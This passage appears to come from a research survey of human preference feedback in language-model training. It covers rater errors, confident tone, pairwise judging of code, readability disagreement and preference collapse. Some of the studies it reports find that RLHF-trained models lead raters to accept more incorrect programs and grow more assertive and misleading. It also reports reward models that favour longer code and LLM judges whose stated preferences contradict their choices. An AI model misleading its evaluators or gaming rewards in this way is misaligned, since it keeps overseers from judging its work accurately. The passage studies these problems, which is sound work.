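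The same pattern appeared in programming, where people had ten minutes to test each program. They accepted 47.9% of the incorrect programs after the model's training, up from 29.6% before it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports part of this finding. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. These figures measure the responses, so they don't show whether people became worse at spotting errors.

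### The effect of a confident tone

A confident tone can also lead raters to miss errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group scored the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5, while another marked specific kinds of error.

Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. People agreed well on what counted as a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on factual errors (0.64), which are harder to spot because they require checking.

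The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. Raters missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them in assertive text. Raters also marked more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

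Raters can prefer a confident, false answer to a hesitant but accurate one. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though good answers may deserve to sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary. They didn't compare the model with its pre-RLHF version, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

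Raters who can't tell which answer is right usually still choose one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when they don't have one. They studied judgements of harm, not fact, and found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Developers could also check raters' consistency on factual questions and add a "can't tell" option. But a consistency check won't catch raters who always trust confident answers, because their choices are consistent.

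### More time and more expertise

The simplest remedy is to give raters more time. The people who set the correct answers for QuALITY had no time limit, so readers evidently can answer these questions when they have time to read the passage. At $12 an hour, 16 minutes of reading costs $3.20, which is expensive for one judgement. But if a rater answers ten questions about the same passage, the reading adds only 32 cents to each.

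More time doesn't help a rater judge an answer about tax law if they can't understand the law. Developers can hire experts instead, but experts also disagree, especially when they have to judge reasoning. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three PhD students in computing compared critiques of model outputs and the revised outputs that followed. Each pair of students agreed on the better revision 73.5% to 79.5% of the time, but on the better critique only 58.5% to 63%. The 200 samples covered several tasks and the students gave preferences, so these figures don't measure how often they were right.

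### Search tools and critiques

Raters can search for sources that an answer leaves out. Nakano and colleagues told one group of raters to check claims with a search engine, but noted that judging facts this way often still takes expertise. The rater has to know what to search for and which results to believe.

Experiments with LLM judges suggest that good reference material can partly make up for limited ability. In *ContextRL* (2026), judges reviewed responses that had wrongly been accepted as correct answers to questions about images. With more reference information, they rejected more of these responses, and the gap between a 32-billion-parameter judge and a 235-billion-parameter one narrowed. People may benefit less, because they can't read a long reference in seconds as a model can.

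In the same experiments, the researchers mixed wrongly accepted answers into a training set of 50,000 examples, up to 30% of the total. Models trained on more of these answers did worse on most tests, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

A model can also write a critique that shows the rater where an answer may be wrong. The critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticised a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model then revised them.

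| Test | Correct on one attempt, without critiques | Correct on one attempt, with critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so critiques added about three correct answers. The gain on IFEval was much larger, perhaps because it is easier to notice that an answer is too long than to notice a chemistry error.

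Critiques helped more on GPQA when the model had 16 attempts, raising the share of questions with at least one correct attempt from 83.8% to 90.4%. Some of those correct attempts were probably lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice. To benefit from them, someone has to pick out the correct attempt, which is the task raters needed help with. The study measured how much critiques help models, not people. A confident objection to a true statement can also mislead raters.

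### Rewarding factual accuracy directly

Developers can also reward a model for factual accuracy instead of for giving answers people prefer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact.

They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims in another model's answers. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim in an answer from Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, Gemma had to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes scored its withdrawals and corrections, and those scores formed part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

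The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which also made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without inserted corrections, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original.

Prasad and colleagues also had Gemini choose between answers from the original and trained models, again without inserted corrections. They asked it to consider completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. Across 1,000 pairs, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. With a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, this is indistinguishable from an even split.

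The even split doesn't show that preferences ignore factual accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was small. Each answer contained about 63 claims that Gemini could check. If ten were false in the original model's answer, about nine would be false in the trained model's, so a judge would have to notice one claim among 63. Prasad and colleagues ran the comparison to look for unwanted changes in style, and they took the even split as a good sign.

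Still, a developer who relied on that comparison would have missed the improvement, which Gemini detected when it checked claims one by one. A 58% reduction might show up in preferences, and human raters might choose differently from Gemini, but this experiment didn't test either possibility.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking every claim with a large model and web search would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps of training, compared with the $3,800 they spent computing rewards with probes. The trained model made about as many claims as before, so a drop in the number of claims doesn't explain why it hallucinated less. Its scores on standard tests also changed little.

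The probes caught only 56% of hallucinations when the trained model was in use, and they were trained on Gemini's verdicts, including any mistakes. Gemini also measured the final results, so a false claim that it consistently marked as true would count as accurate in both training and testing. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

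## Which parts of coding can people judge by comparison?

Raters can check a program by running it, whereas they may need a lawyer to check an answer about tax law. How much they learn from running the program depends on what they want to know.

A machine can check whether a web page for booking a village hall rejects double bookings, how fast it responds and whether its code contains known security flaws. Someone who tries the page can say whether the calendar is confusing. People who read the code can judge whether another programmer could easily understand it.

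Developers rarely need raters' opinions on a quality of code that a machine can check. But somebody has to write the tests, and some programs won't run without particular hardware or the right versions of other software. Without tests or a way to run the program, developers may have to rely on people's judgement, so it matters how good that judgement is.

### How well developers spot the better program

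*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured this with CodePrefBench, a collection of 1,364 pairs of programs. For 1,219 pairs, a machine had already established which program was better. The other 145 are pairs where three developers agreed on which program they would rather use.

Eighteen software developers, nearly all with more than two years' programming experience, judged the pairs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

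| | Correctness | Speed | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Machine check | tests | count of processor instructions | security scanner |
| Average time per developer | 6.8 min | about 9 min | about 9 min |
| "Very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Majority right | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| No winner | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Majority wrong | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |
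| Accuracy, with no winner counting as half right | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |

The rows for right, undecided and wrong verdicts are calculated from the accuracy figures and the ranges that Liu and colleagues give for undecided pairs. The developers usually saw no difference in security between the programs. They usually did pick one program as faster, but in a fifth of all pairs they picked the slower one.

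They reported "high" or "very high" confidence in every judgement, so keeping only the confident judgements would not have reduced either weakness.

Liu and colleagues conclude that 15.1% to 40.3% of tasks remain unsolved, depending on the criterion, even though each pair took 23.4 minutes of developers' time on average. They estimate the cost at $6.10 per pair, but that assumes California's minimum wage, and experienced programmers usually earn far more.

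The pairs were also easier than many that arise in training, because the researchers left out pairs without a clear winner. In the correctness pairs, a person wrote the right program and a language model wrote the wrong one, so differences in style may have revealed which program was right in some pairs.

The developers still did much better than the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who judged one program at a time. Seeing a correct program next to the incorrect one probably helped, as did combining three opinions.

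On correctness, the developers also beat every language model in the study. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 68.9%. In their notes, the developers mention testing programs by hand, while the models could only read the code. The models were from 2024, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Why security flaws are hard to see

Suppose two functions look up a customer by name. One pastes whatever the user types into a database query, and the other treats it only as a name. Both return the right record for "Maria". But if an attacker types database code, the first function may return every customer's record.

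A developer who runs both functions on ordinary names sees no difference. To find the flaw, they have to know that this kind of query is dangerous or think of an attack to try. General programming experience doesn't guarantee either.

A scanner checks code for a list of dangerous patterns, and language models seem to have learned many of the same patterns. Mistral Large 2, the best model on security, chose the safer program 99.5% of the time. But a scanner had selected the flaws in these pairs of programs, so the result doesn't show how well models spot flaws that scanners miss.

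Comparisons also depend on whether the question names a criterion. Liu and colleagues trained small models to compare programs by a stated criterion, then removed the criterion from the prompt. Accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for another. People asked only which program is better may likewise overlook security.

If most raters call two programs equally secure when one is safer, their votes do little to train the policy to write the safer one. A security scanner provides a better training signal for this than more raters would.

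### Trying the program before voting

Raters are more useful when a program's important qualities are visible on the screen. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website where users ask for a program, try versions from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users can click through the programs and edit the code. Both versions appear at the same time, so a faster model gains no advantage.

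Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run. Two experienced programmers then ran the programs from 470 of these conversations and cast their own votes. One agreed with the original users 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

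That is higher than the 73% agreement among the contractors who judged InstructGPT's replies. Running the programs may explain some of the difference, but the requests and the raters were different too. In many of the remaining disagreements, both programs worked but handled input or error messages differently.

Models served as judges in a more direct test of what running the code adds. They tried to predict users' votes from the code alone, then from the code and its results, such as screenshots and error logs. For the seven commercial models, seeing the results raised average accuracy by about 7 percentage points, though the gain varied by topic.

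| Topic | Average gain from seeing results (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Diagrams | 14.7 |
| Problem solving | 9.2 |
| Scientific computing | 7.9 |
| Games | 6.3 |
| Web design | 4.7 |
| Creative coding | 3.4 |

It makes sense that diagrams gained the most, since a diagram is hard to picture from its code. Zhuo and colleagues write that problem solving gained less than other topics, but for these seven models it had the second-largest gain. Web design may have gained little because the judges got only a screenshot of the opening screen and couldn't click on anything.

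Some judges did worse with the extra information. InternVL3-78B, an open model, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. All the judges were models, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would change their votes after running the code.

In 72% of the recorded sessions, users interacted with the result for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a broken button, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only with unusual input.

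Once a program worked, users often commented on its appearance or asked for more features. One user tested an event planner by entering a date, a time and a video link. In the next message, they called the design boring and asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours.

### Voting from inside a code editor

Programmers often accept suggested code without running it. Copilot Arena, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, shows them two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other, and counts accepting one as a vote for the model that wrote it. Chi, Chen and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users this way (*Copilot Arena*, 2025).

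These votes come from real work, so the users know what the code is for. But the median vote took only 7 seconds, and users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. If some votes went to the top suggestion automatically and position had no effect on the rest, about 72% of the votes would be automatic, and only the other 3,200 or so would contain any information about the code.

Chi and colleagues put the suggestions in random order, which prevents this bias from favouring one model but doesn't recover the lost information. They found that users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top suggestion, so users may have read it and decided it was good enough without giving the other one much thought.

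### Websites and games

Voters can take more time to judge a website and can see much more of it. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,858 comparisons of websites and browser games made by Arena users in July 2026. Most of the researchers work for Arena. They removed ties, sites that failed to build and votes by people who had spent less than one minute or more than ten.

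Users spent a median of 188 seconds before voting. The median website had 1,540 lines of code, so reading both versions in that time would take about 16 lines a second. Users almost certainly voted on how the sites looked and what they did.

Users' votes on games depend heavily on first impressions. In a separate experiment, Chi and colleagues trained reward models on recordings of play, without the code. A model that received only the first frame predicted 64% of users' votes, and one that received 26 frames predicted 69%. Most of the information that helped the models predict votes was therefore in the first frame, before anyone had played.

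They also had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, predict votes on the whole collection. It matched users' choices 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot as well, and 69.1% when another model had also operated the site and recorded the result. Another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did about equally well with or without the recordings. These figures measure agreement between a model and users, so they don't show how often two users would agree.

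Chi and colleagues then trained a small model to build websites, using either a reward model that scored code or one that scored recordings of the site in use. In both cases, training also penalised sites that failed to build or display. The model trained on recording scores wrote 35.7% less code, and 11.5% of its sites failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the one trained on code scores.

A reward model that scores code can give longer code higher scores regardless of quality, even though users never saw the code's length. Recordings are closer to what users judged. Among sites that worked, training on recordings raised the coding model's win rate against its original version by 6.7 percentage points. Arena's own automated judge picked the winners, so this is weaker evidence than new user votes would be.

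### Users and tests rank models differently

When people vote on code, the resulting model rankings are closer to rankings from other users' votes than to those from automatically scored benchmarks. BigCodeArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with Arena's ranking for coding conversations, but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which scores Python programs by running tests. Copilot Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Arena's coding ranking and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three automatically scored benchmarks.

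Each ranking covers at most ten models. With ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so we can't conclude much from the exact figures.

Users may also have been doing different tasks from those in the tests, rather than ignoring correctness. Problems like those in programming contests made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. When Chi and colleagues compared these problems with work on websites and servers, 28 of 90 win rates between pairs of models changed by more than about 17 percentage points. Changing the programming language produced only six changes that large.

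BigCodeArena's overall ranking of models had a correlation of 0.50 with that of WebDev Arena, a site for comparing web pages. The correlation rose to 0.68 when Zhuo and colleagues used only votes on basic web pages. A developer who wants a model to build websites should therefore collect votes on websites.

### Why a web page suits comparison better than a back-end function

A back-end function runs on a server, out of the user's sight. Suppose one calculates the charge for hiring the village hall. If two correct versions return £45, running them gives a rater no reason to prefer either. If one returns £45 and the other £54, the rater has to know the hall's prices to choose, and anyone who knows the prices can write a test instead.

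People can judge which of two working booking pages is easier to use. One calendar may show free evenings immediately, while the other makes users go through three menus to find them. It would be hard to write a test for "easy to use", but a person can try both pages in a few minutes. That person is also the kind of user the page is for, so their preference is direct evidence of quality.

A web page also depends on code that the user can't see. A page might confirm a booking without saving it, and the user wouldn't find out until the day of the booking. A developer can use tests to reject pages with faults like this, then ask people to compare the rest.

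Some user complaints can be turned into automatic checks. Chi and colleagues turned complaints about games into requirements, such as that a character must be able to stand on platforms, and had GPT 5.6 Sol check whether each game met them. The model identified 71.1% of broken requirements when it could play the game and 63.0% when it could only inspect the code. Automatic checks of visible behaviour therefore still miss many faults that players notice.

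### Comparing attempts with the same test result

Tests give a clear result, but they don't distinguish between two failed attempts. Suppose a coding agent, a model that searches and edits files to fix a bug, fails twice. It gets a reward of 0 both times, even if it found the faulty file and made a sensible but incomplete change in one attempt and never found the file in the other.

This is a particular problem for training methods that compare each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

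*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses comparisons to recover some of the lost information. For each task, the method works as follows.

1. The agent makes several attempts, and tests sort them into passes and failures.
2. A program shortens the record of each failed attempt. It removes the agent's private reasoning, keeps its actions and cuts long outputs.
3. The same model that made the attempts compares the failures in pairs. It picks the one that made more useful progress and says whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. It also has a correct solution to consult, which it didn't have during the attempts.
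4. A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score for each failed attempt, with stronger preferences counting for more.
5. Scores close to the group's average become 0, and the rest become small rewards or penalties of at most 0.15.

If four attempts fail and two of them are about average, the best might receive 0.15, the two average ones 0, and the worst −0.15. An attempt that passes the tests still receives 1. A failed attempt can never score higher than a successful one, however highly the model rates it.

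Wu and colleagues compared this method with training on test results alone. The table shows the share of tasks solved in two collections of real software problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With comparisons | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
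| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

The differences are small but all positive. The smallest gain on SWE-bench Verified, 1.1 percentage points, is less than the 1.7-point standard deviation across the three runs of the model trained on tests alone. The smaller model scored 30.9% after 270 steps with random rewards of the same size, so the choices seem to matter, not just the extra variation in rewards.

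Comparing successful attempts as well gave 33.1%, almost the same as comparing only failures (33.2%), and required more comparisons. On these tasks, the preferences were most useful where the tests provided no further training signal.

No person made these comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well human raters would do. They would probably need the correct solution too, and a lot of time. When eight attempts at a task fail, the method makes 20 comparisons, which would take one rater 2.6 hours at the 7.8 minutes each developer spent on a pair in CodePrefBench. An agent's record of dozens of actions may also take longer to judge than two short programs.

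## Do programmers agree on what readable code is?

Two programs can pass the same tests and run equally fast, but a programmer may find one easier to read. Tests can't determine which is more readable, so readability seems well suited to pairwise comparison. It also matters more as models write more code, because somebody usually has to review, debug and maintain it. But a reward model can learn what "readable" means from raters only if they roughly agree on the meaning.

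### The same four lines scored 1 and 5

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, asked 120 computer science students to rate 100 pieces of Java, averaging 7.7 lines each, from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). The researchers left "readability" undefined because they wanted the students' own idea of it.

Some students rated the readability of a four-line piece of code 5, and others rated it 1. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, think some liked its brevity, while others objected to the missing indentation and to names such as "jj_scanpos".

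On average, a student's scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the mean scores of the whole group, but individual students agreed with one another much less. In Shape of Code's *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* (2012), a reanalysis of the same data, the average correlation between two students was about 0.20 in the first year of the course and 0.37 in the third and fourth years. These results are consistent with the group correlation, because two students who each have a correlation of 0.55 with the group's shared view, and have nothing else in common, should have a correlation of about 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.30, with each other.

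Average judgments were much more stable than individual ones. The second-year students' combined ranking of the snippets correlated at 0.82 with that of the third- and fourth-year students, using Kendall's tau, a stricter measure.

Buse and Weimer then trained a model to predict the average from simple features such as line length. Its scores correlated with the average at 0.71, so it predicted the average better than a typical rater did. They write that averaging captures what raters have in common and leaves out most personal preference. A reward model does much the same. That helps when raters differ because of carelessness, but not when they differ in preferences that users want the model to respect.

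Average scores can also hide strong but opposing preferences. Buse and Weimer found that comments affected readability scores less than blank lines did. Perhaps few students cared about comments, but the result would look the same if some liked them and others found them distracting.

### Do raters contradict themselves?

Buse and Weimer showed students each snippet only once. Repeating some of them would have helped to separate taste from carelessness. Vitale and colleagues looked for contradictions indirectly. They drew 384 random pairs of snippets from this dataset, each with the two scores one student had given, and looked for anything in the code that could explain the scores. They accepted reasons they disagreed with, such as a preference for less descriptive names. They did the same with a second dataset, in which nine students had rated 200 longer pieces of Java.

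The researchers found no explanation for 121 pairs in the first dataset (32%) and 90 in the second (23%). These are only possible contradictions, since a student may have had a reason the researchers didn't think of. Some are also mild. In the example they print, a student called one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable, ratings that may differ by only one point.

Vitale and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn one developer's taste. They gave GPT-4o three code snippets that a developer had rated and had it predict whether that developer would call other snippets readable, neutral or unreadable. They compared it with a general model that had learned only from everyone else's ratings. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three categories, where 1 is perfect.

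| Dataset | General model | GPT-4o with three personal examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine students, 200 snippets | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Buse and Weimer's students | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.35 |

The personalised model did slightly worse than the general model overall, and much worse at spotting the snippets that Buse and Weimer's students found unreadable, with an F1 score of 0.20 to 0.23 against about 0.46.

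This was a hard test for personalisation, because GPT-4o was given only three ratings, while the general model was trained on hundreds or thousands. With no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.35 on the nine students' ratings, so the personal examples may have helped a little. But a general model can't do well either. Even one that always predicted the most common verdict on each snippet would score only 0.53 on the nine students' ratings and 0.39 on Buse and Weimer's. The rest of the variation in ratings is either personal taste, which a better model could learn, or unpredictable noise.

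### Strangers and colleagues

Professional programmers might agree more than students. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 390 Java programmers, who each judged about seven of 120 snippets written by ChatGPT. Before saying whether a snippet was readable, they rated it on 12 aspects, such as naming, nesting and length, which the researchers had drawn from interviews with developers. The researchers intended the aspects to give everyone the same idea of readability.

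Agreement was still very low. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.14. Advanced programmers agreed with each other only slightly more than beginners did, with an alpha of 0.16 compared with 0.04.

Later that year, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with ten developers at one company, JetBrains. Their experience ranged from under two years to over ten, but they had all worked on a shared codebase. Each rated the same 30 snippets on five-point scales. This time the measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the snippets rather than the raters. It was 0.78 for readability and between 0.53 and 0.81 for 11 of the 12 aspects. The developers seem not to have understood the question about the other aspect,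 the balance of coloured blocks on the screen, for which the correlation was −0.03.

It's tempting to conclude that colleagues agree more than five times as well as strangers, but 0.14 and 0.78 don't measure the same thing. Alpha describes the reliability of single judgements. An intraclass correlation can describe either one rater or the average of all ten, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't say which they calculated. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of ten is

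10r / (1 + 9r)

If 0.78 is the reliability of an average of ten judgements, then the reliability of a single judgement is only 0.26. If single judgements by the 390 programmers had a reliability of 0.14, an average of ten would reach about 0.62. The real difference in reliability between single judgements could therefore be as small as 0.14 against 0.26.

The surveys also asked different questions. The first asked whether code was readable, yes or no, and a majority said yes for most snippets. When one answer is common, people often agree by chance, and alpha corrects for this. If 75% of all votes were "readable", for example, an alpha of 0.14 would mean that two programmers gave the same answer 68% of the time, compared with 62.5% by chance. A five-point scale can also show differences between two readable snippets that a yes-or-no question misses.

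Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest two explanations: the ten developers shared conventions from working on the same code, and the earlier data had many gaps because each programmer saw only a few snippets. The shared conventions are a plausible cause, but confirming this would require an experiment that gives colleagues and strangers the same snippets and questions.

### Which of two working programs would you choose?

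All these raters scored one snippet at a time, so differences in leniency could explain some of the disagreement. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts to compare programs, using 2,944 pairs of Python programs that each solved the same problem in two ways. They hired 73 experts with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering, and three of them judged each pair.

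The programs in each pair differed in one of four respects: how many comments they had, how far they split the work into small functions (modularity), how much time or memory they needed (complexity), or how readable they were according to a formula. For comments and modularity, the researchers had a language model rewrite existing code, then checked the results. In the other pairs, people had written both programs.

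Experts saw a note explaining the difference between the two programs, such as "minimal" against "extensive" commenting. They then rated which one they would choose in their daily work, from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. The table shows the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair.

| Difference between the programs | Average gap, in points |
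| --- | --- |
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

One pair of programs generated Fibonacci numbers, with few comments in version A and many in version B. The three experts rated the pair 5, 1 and 1, meaning that one strongly preferred version B and the other two preferred version A.

If two people ignored the programs and each picked a whole number from 0 to 5 at random, with every number equally likely, their average gap would be 35/18, or about 1.94, almost exactly the figure for commenting. This doesn't show that the experts answered at random, because real ratings are rarely spread evenly over a scale. Random answers from 1 to 4 would have an average gap of 1.25, and random answers of only 0 or 5 would have one of 2.5. Experts with firm but opposite views can also produce the same average gap as experts who don't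 care.

The gap also doesn't measure how often experts chose different programs. Ratings of 0 and 2 are two points apart, but both favour A. Ratings of 2 and 3 are only one point apart but favour different programs, a disagreement that matters more for preference training.

The ranking of the four differences is probably more informative than their size. Experts disagreed most about comments and least about readability. In the readability pairs, the more readable program was also less complex, so it had more than one advantage. Extra comments help some readers and hinder others.

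### Language models as raters

Replacing programmers with a single LLM judge may not give a developer consistent verdicts either. Mokhova and colleagues tested 13 models and found that most were inconsistent with their own verdicts.

Each model first chose between two descriptions, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and then, in a new session, between two programs that matched those descriptions. The models also saw the options in swapped order, to test whether they made the same choice. Choosing at random would give 50% on both tests.

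| Model | Chose the program that matched its stated preference | Made the same choice after a swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B looks consistent on the first test only because it kept choosing the option in the same position, regardless of its content. The three commercial models usually preferred one style in words and the opposite style in code. Putting both questions in the same conversation didn't help, and Claude's match rate fell to 15%. Newer models may do better, but a developer should run both tests before relying on a model.

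Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale. Qwen3-Coder-30B's ratings differed from the experts' mean by 1.25 points on average, while two experts differed from each other by 1.74. Comparing these figures favors the model, because the mean lies between the experts' individual ratings. For the Fibonacci programs, the three experts' ratings differ by 2.67 points on average, and their mean is 2.33. Claude's rating of 2 was only a third of a point from that mean, although no expert gave that rating.

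GPT-5 mini gave each rating about as often as the experts did, but its ratings of individual pairs still differed from the experts' mean rating by 1.85 points. A model can learn how often programmers like extra comments without learning which programs need them.

### Noise, context and taste

Suppose raters choose the densely commented version of a program over the sparsely commented one 60% of the time. This result has at least three possible explanations, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish between them. Asking each rater about the same pair again would help.

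| Reason for the split | What happens on the second occasion | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise: each rater has only a slight preference, and picks dense comments 60% of the time | Raters repeat their choice 52% of the time | More judgements, or a clearer question |
| Context: raters imagine different projects | Raters repeat their choice unless they imagine a different project | Describing the project |
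| Taste: 60% of raters always want dense comments and 40% never do | Raters always repeat their choice | Letting each user or team decide |

The possible contradictions that Vitale and colleagues found suggest that some of the disagreement is noise. Context also seems to matter, since the 25 working programmers surveyed by Mokhova and colleagues confirmed that project requirements affect their choices on all four dimensions. Some experts' written reasons show the influence of context. Two experts preferred the slower of two programs that found the greatest common divisor of two numbers, while a third slightly preferred the faster one because the other would waste time on large inputs. The task didn't say how large the inputs would be, so each expert had to guess.

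What counts as readable can also depend on the programming language and the purpose of the code. A comment on every line may suit a tutorial but annoy the team that maintains a payment system.

Programmers differ in taste when they consistently make different choices from one another even with the same project in mind. None of these studies measured taste directly, which would require asking people repeatedly about the same project. The large disagreements over comments may be mostly taste, mostly context or a mixture.

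### How 60% becomes 98%

The formula used for sycophancy also shows how preference training can turn a modest majority preference into a nearly universal style. If raters choose dense comments 60% of the time, the fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of dense comments by 1.5^(1/β). The next table starts from three reference models, which write dense comments 10%, 50% and 80% of the time.

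| KL penalty | From 10% | From 50% | From 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 14% | 60% | 86% |
| β = 0.2 | 46% | 88% | 97% |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 98% | more than 99% |

With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the policy writes dense comments 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer them. At β = 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time and almost never uses the style that the other 40% of raters preferred. This near-total loss of the minority's choice is called preference collapse. It can happen even when the reward model predicts the votes perfectly, so it is a different problem from optimising an inaccurate reward model.

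However, matching the raters' proportions wouldn't satisfy more users. Suppose 60% of users always want dense comments and 40% never do. A policy that writes dense comments 60% of the time, regardless of who is asking, gives 52% of users what they want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The collapsed policy, which nearly always writes dense comments, satisfies almost 60%. Random variation would also be a nuisance in a shared project, where each new function might have a different style. To do better than 60%, the policy needs information about the user or the project.

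Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data. Mokhova and colleagues cite *Distributional Preference Learning* by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) for the warning that hidden context can mislead preference learning. As the title suggests, the paper proposes learning a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide distribution can show a developer a disagreement that an average would hide.

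Recording the context can remove the conflict. Suppose five-eighths of the comparisons come from people learning to program, who choose dense comments 90% of the time, and the rest come from experienced programmers, who choose them 10% of the time. Overall, dense comments are chosen 60% of the time, so without further information the policy is the one in the table. If each prompt includes the user's experience level, the reward model can learn a gap of ln 9 for learners and −ln 9 for experienced programmers. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the policy then writes dense comments for 90% of learners and 10% of experienced programmers. A weaker penalty moves these figures towards 100% and 0%, which now matches what most people in each group want.

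### Style guides, linters and stated criteria

Many teams already settle some arguments about readability with a style guide, which may require four spaces of indentation, named constants and a comment at the top of every function. A linter, a program that checks code against such rules, can then supply a verifiable reward with almost no effort, even if programmers disagree about whether four spaces look better than two. Buse and Weimer point out that coding standards exist mainly to keep different people's code uniform, which is a separate goal from making it readable.

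A linter can count nested loops or find lines that do several things at once. The JetBrains developers agreed fairly well about both, so human comparisons may add little there. Naming is harder to check automatically, and it was among the aspects most strongly related to the developers' readability ratings. A linter can reject a one-letter name, but it can't check whether a name like "total" accurately describes the value it refers to.

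Automatic scores for readability as a whole are less dependable. Sergeyuk and colleagues compared four published scoring models with the majority verdicts of their 390 programmers. The best model had a correlation of 0.33 with those verdicts, and the other three were close to 0. One of the four rated 118 of the 120 snippets readable. Such scores may also favour conventional code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports that code by language models scores about as well as human-written code or slightly better, perhaps because it appears more standardised.

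Telling raters what to look for takes little effort, but it wasn't enough for the 390 programmers, who still disagreed after considering all 12 aspects. A list of aspects doesn't show how much each one matters. If one version has better names and the other is shorter, two raters can agree on both facts and still choose different versions. Raters also need priorities, such as "clear names matter more than length".

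General instructions to the model may not help much either. Sergeyuk and colleagues had ChatGPT write some programs from a plain request and others from prompts that asked for good programming practice, one of which included an example. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to the four automatic scores, though these had matched human opinion poorly. A specific request for short functions and no comments is much less open to interpretation.

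### Checking whether people understand the code

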